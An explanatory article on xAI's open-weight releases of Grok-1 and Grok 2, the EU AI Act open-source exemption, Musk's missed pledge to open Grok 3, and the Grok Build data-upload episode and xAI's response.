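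Grok 2 would probably not qualify for the exemption. Five weeks before the release, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission reads the law. An open-source license should let people use the model without restrictions, apart from requirements to credit the developer and to pass the model on under similar terms. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include bans on commercial use, limits based on the number of users, and requirements to buy a separate commercial license for some uses. Llama 3's cap on users clearly falls under these examples, and Kimi K3's separate agreement probably does. Grok 2's no-training clause isn't among them, but it still restricts use.

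xAI might appeal to an exception for safety. The Commission is more lenient than OSI here and accepts proportionate terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Parts of the acceptable use policy, such as the rule against harming people, might pass. The no-training clause would be much harder to defend on these grounds. It forbids using Grok 2's answers to improve a harmless general-purpose model, yet allows fine-tuning Grok 2 itself, which is the more direct way to get a dangerous version of it.

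The Commission also expects a provider to publish information about the model's capabilities and limitations. xAI's download page has instructions for running Grok 2 but nothing on either subject. But the Commission doesn't require the detailed description of training data that OSI wants, and xAI meets its condition that the model be free of charge.

Even with a better license, xAI might not have qualified for the exemption, which excludes models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risks of the most capable models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or individual steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones.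 xAI could plausibly have argued this in August 2025, when Grok 2 was a year behind the leading models.

It is less clear when these duties begin. A model counts as on the EU market once it is first available there, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) lists chatbots and paid developer access among the ways this can happen. If xAI offered Grok 2 to Europeans in either form before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the download was the model's first appearance in the EU, the duties applied immediately, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the exemption.

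## Did Musk keep his promises to open Grok 2 and Grok 3?

Musk kept his promise to open Grok 2, but about six months after he first said the release was coming soon. He has not kept his promise to open Grok 3. On 23 August 2025 he said it would be opened in "about 6 months", which meant around 23 February 2026. By 6 December 2026, xAI was 286 days past that date.

| Date | What Musk said | What happened |
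|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | xAI would open Grok | xAI released Grok-1 six days later |
| October 2024 | xAI opens each earlier version as it creates the next | xAI was late by this rule with both Grok 2 and Grok 3 |
| February 2025 | xAI would open Grok 2 soon | xAI released it on 23 August 2025 |
| Early August 2025 | Grok 2 would come "next week" | It came a week or so later than that |
| 23 August 2025 | Grok 3 would follow in about six months | No release by early December 2026 |
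| February 2026 | "Yes", xAI would open Grok 3 | No release by early December 2026 |

### Grok-1 and Grok 2

xAI was quickest with its first model. Musk posted in March 2024 that the company would open Grok, and it did so six days later, according to It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source*. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), dated 17 March, describes the files as the raw model from a training phase that ended in October 2023. The public therefore got the weights about five months after xAI finished making them, and under Apache 2.0, which xAI dropped for Grok 2.

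xAI launched Grok 2 on 13 August 2024, together with a smaller version called Grok-2 mini. It released neither code nor weights for either model, TechTarget reported. Even so, Bradley Shimmin, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, compared the company in the same article to open-source model makers such as Meta and Alibaba.

In October 2024, Musk said that xAI's general practice is to open each prior version as it creates the next one. xAI had opened only one model by then, Grok-1, and the dates fit his description only loosely. It released Grok-1's weights 149 days before Grok 2 launched. That matches the description if "creates" means that development of the next model has started, since xAI was presumably already working on Grok 2 in March 2024. Under that reading, xAI should have opened Grok 2 while it was still building Grok 3. If Musk instead meant that xAI opens the old model when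 the new one launches, Grok 2 was due in February 2025.

That month, at the Grok 3 launch, Musk said that Grok 2 would be next. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source* reported that the release would happen "shortly". It also gave a warning that holds up well: companies sometimes say "open source" while holding something back, and xAI could win goodwill and free work from outside developers by giving away an old model while charging for the new one.

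Musk had promised the release "shortly", but it took six months. In early August 2025 he said it would happen "next week" and explained that xAI had been "fighting fires". xAI released the weights on 23 August, 375 days after Grok 2's launch. Grok 4 was already out by then, so the released model was two generations old.

The excuse is believable for a delay of a few weeks but less so for six months. xAI published the weights with a page of instructions and no paper, so the release can't have needed much writing, though someone did have to prepare a license and make sure the files ran in SGLang.

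### The Grok 3 pledge

By the October 2024 rule, xAI was already late in opening Grok 3 when Musk made his pledge, because Grok 4 had replaced it. His "about 6 months" gave the company more time. The date was still plausible, because Grok 3 would by then be about a year old, roughly Grok 2's age when xAI released its weights.

Musk had promised to release Grok 3's weights, but some of the coverage made it sound like a new product. The National's headline was *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk* (2025), and Engadget called Grok 3 "upcoming", although paying subscribers had been using it since February. The National's article did mention an open-source timeline, which it presented as a way for xAI to challenge OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and to attract developers, start-ups and research institutions. xAI was thus getting credit for the release six months before it was due.

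On 8 February 2026, about two weeks before the deadline, someone on X asked Musk about making Grok 3 openly available, and he answered "Yes". He was only repeating his promise, this time without a date, and xAI did not release the weights that day. TechBriefly nevertheless wrote that the answer "fulfills a pledge Musk made in August 2025", and Çıtak (2026), in *Musk confirms*, also treated it as fulfillment.

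Both articles also said that xAI opens its older models once the newer ones are stable. Çıtak called this "a consistent strategy", but two releases, one of them long delayed, are thin evidence for that. Such a strategy would also make the continued wait for Grok 3 harder to explain, because Grok 3 already had a stable successor. In August 2026 xAI released Grok 4.6, which scored about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a widely followed index of model ability, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026).

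The deadline passed without a release. In July 2026 It's FOSS found "no sign of Grok 3 on Hugging Face", and Reddit users were complaining about its absence, according to Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. In November 2026 Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, appealed for Grok to be opened.

The latest dated evidence is from 4 December 2026, when Epoch AI's *Grok 3* page still listed the model as "closed weights". That label isn't conclusive by itself, because the same page marks as closed an xAI model dated 12 December 2024, which is presumably the late version of Grok 2 and may be the version xAI released. But Delangue's appeal was only weeks old, and the only Grok language models known to be on xAI's Hugging Face account were Grok-1 and Grok 2. So it is fairly safe to say that xAI had not released Grok 3. By 6 December,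 470 days had passed since Musk's pledge, about two and a half times as long as he had said it would take.

### What xAI opened instead

xAI did publish other things in 2026. In January it released the code that ranks posts in X's "For You" feed, and in May it followed up with a substantial update, as promised. It's FOSS contrasts this with the partial version of the algorithm that Musk had the company publish in 2023, which never got its promised update.

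The ranking code decides which posts a user sees on X. It is built on a Grok-based transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models), so people understandably mention it alongside Grok 3. Downloading the code can teach someone about how X works, but it doesn't help them run Grok 3.

The second release followed a privacy complaint. Grok Build is xAI's coding agent, which developers run from the command line to have Grok work on their software. Willison (2026) reported in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that running it in a folder could upload the whole folder to xAI's cloud storage. One user had run it in a home directory and watched it upload passwords, private login keys, documents and photos. Musk promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted", and on 15 July 2026 xAI published the tool's entire code under Apache 2.0.

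According to Eastmoney's *马斯克旗下SpaceXAI宣布开源Grok Build* (2026), xAI also said that Grok Build had always respected "zero data retention", a setting under which xAI keeps none of a customer's data, and that all users had been able to turn off uploads. The early test version retained data by default for users without zero data retention. xAI said it had switched off this default for everyone on 12 July and was deleting the coding data it had kept.

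This account covers what xAI stored and who could opt out, but it doesn't explain why a coding tool needed to upload someone's photos. Publishing the code was still a sensible response, because outside programmers could now check what the tool sends. The published code did not include the Grok model. The tool collects a developer's files and instructions and passes them to Grok, whose weights are separate.

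On the same day, Musk pledged to open X's whole codebase. Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash*, connected the pledge to criticism of how Grok had handled users' code. Musk said the code would be released, without exceptions, once xAI had finished an internal review for security vulnerabilities. He also invited outside reviewers to confirm that the published code matches what X runs.

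That last part goes further than anything xAI has offered for its models. No outsider has confirmed that the Grok 2 weights on Hugging Face are the ones xAI ran for users in 2024. But Musk tied the pledge to the end of a review, an even looser deadline than "about 6 months". The YouTuber JerryRigEverything replied, "Don't you say this every few months?"

Even if Musk releases all of X's code, that won't substitute for releasing Grok 3's weights, because nobody can work out a model's weights from the software around it.

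### Why the delay?

xAI has given no known public reason for missing the Grok 3 date, so every explanation is conjecture. Musk doesn't seem to have turned against open models in principle, since he spoke in support of open-weight AI in July 2026.

The commentator Penchan offers a commercial explanation. In 2024, xAI was a latecomer that needed attention, engineers and outside developers. Giving away Grok-1 helped it attract all three and present itself as more open than OpenAI. Then SpaceX bought xAI, and the combined company moved toward a stock market listing. Its models now had to earn money for shareholders, so it stopped giving them away. Penchan adds that AI companies often favor openness when they are behind and abandon it once they are ahead or have started making money.

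This makes sense for xAI's newest model, but Musk never promised to release that one. It explains less about Grok 3, which few customers would now choose over Grok 4.6. The merger is also an awkward explanation, because Musk announced the deal, which valued xAI at $250 billion, less than a week before he answered "Yes" about Grok 3. If the merger ruled out a release, he either didn't know it yet or answered carelessly. The new owners could also have decided against a release later.

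Competing priorities may also explain the delay, and this explanation is the closest to the reason Musk gave for Grok 2. xAI had urgent legal problems in early 2026. TechBriefly reported that 37 state attorneys general had started coordinated legal action against it over content moderation, that California regulators had ordered it to fix its image generator, and that the European Commission had extended orders requiring X to keep internal documents about its algorithms. Yet xAI still published the feed code in January, updated it in May and released Grok Build within days of the complaint. Lack of time probably explains some of the delay, but after nine months it mostly means that xAI gave other work priority.

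Safety would be a good reason to withhold Grok 3, since xAI couldn't undo a release. If that were xAI's reason, it could have said so and would have looked more responsible. The safety argument also weakened as other developers released models that were about as capable. Epoch AI gives Grok 3 a score of 138 on its general index of ability, and gives 137 to an open-weight model that Alibaba released on 29 April 2025, four months before Musk made the pledge. Anyone who wanted to misuse a model at about Grok 3's level could therefore already download one.

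The same comparison undermines the commercial explanation, since a rival would gain little from a model it could already match for free. xAI might worry more that the weights would reveal something about its methods or give material to people who want to sue over its training data, but there is no evidence for either concern.

### What a late release is worth

Delay removes most of an open model's value for people who just want to use it. Epoch AI ranked Grok 3 sixth of 102 models on its index when the model came out. By December 2026 it had fallen to 138th of 248, tied with three others, because developers had released many better models. The top score on the index had reached 173.

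| Test | Grok 3 | Alibaba's open-weight model of April 2025 | Best score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 68% | 66% | 97% |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 53% | 40% | 88% |
| Fiction.liveBench (understanding long stories) | 58% | 74% | 97% |

Grok 3's weights would have been useful in August 2025, especially for programming, though even then a company could get a similar model from Alibaba. In December 2026, a company would need a special reason to choose Grok 3. Small models had also improved. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that runs on a laptop. Grok 3 may need even more hardware than Grok 2, but xAI hasn't published its size.

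The missed date also hurts anyone who planned around it. A start-up that expected Grok 3 in February 2026 might have put off choosing another model without knowing what license Grok 3 would have. The license text that xAI revised in November 2025 could cover later models, but xAI hasn't said that Grok 3 will use it. Musk's "Yes" didn't include a date, so it didn't help such a company plan.

Researchers lose less, because they can still study many of their questions with an old model. Grok 3 used about ten times as much computing power as its predecessor, according to The National. With both sets of weights, researchers could compare two successive flagship models from one company and look for what changed inside them. That comparison would be nearly as interesting in 2027 as in 2025.

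Other research has to happen while people are still using the model. TechTarget reported that in August 2024, shortly before Grok 2 launched, five US states wrote to Musk because Grok had spread false information about ballot deadlines and Kamala Harris. Downloadable weights would have let outsiders repeatedly test how Grok 2 handled questions about the November election, and given xAI a chance to fix any problems before people voted. xAI released the weights nine months after the election.

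Researchers can also learn more by running the downloaded model next to the online one. Differences between the two could show how much of a chatbot's behavior comes from hidden instructions, filters or web search rather than from the weights. For the December 2024 version of Grok 2, they had only about three weeks to do this before xAI retired the online model. For Grok 3, they will be able to do it only if xAI is still running the model online when the weights are released.
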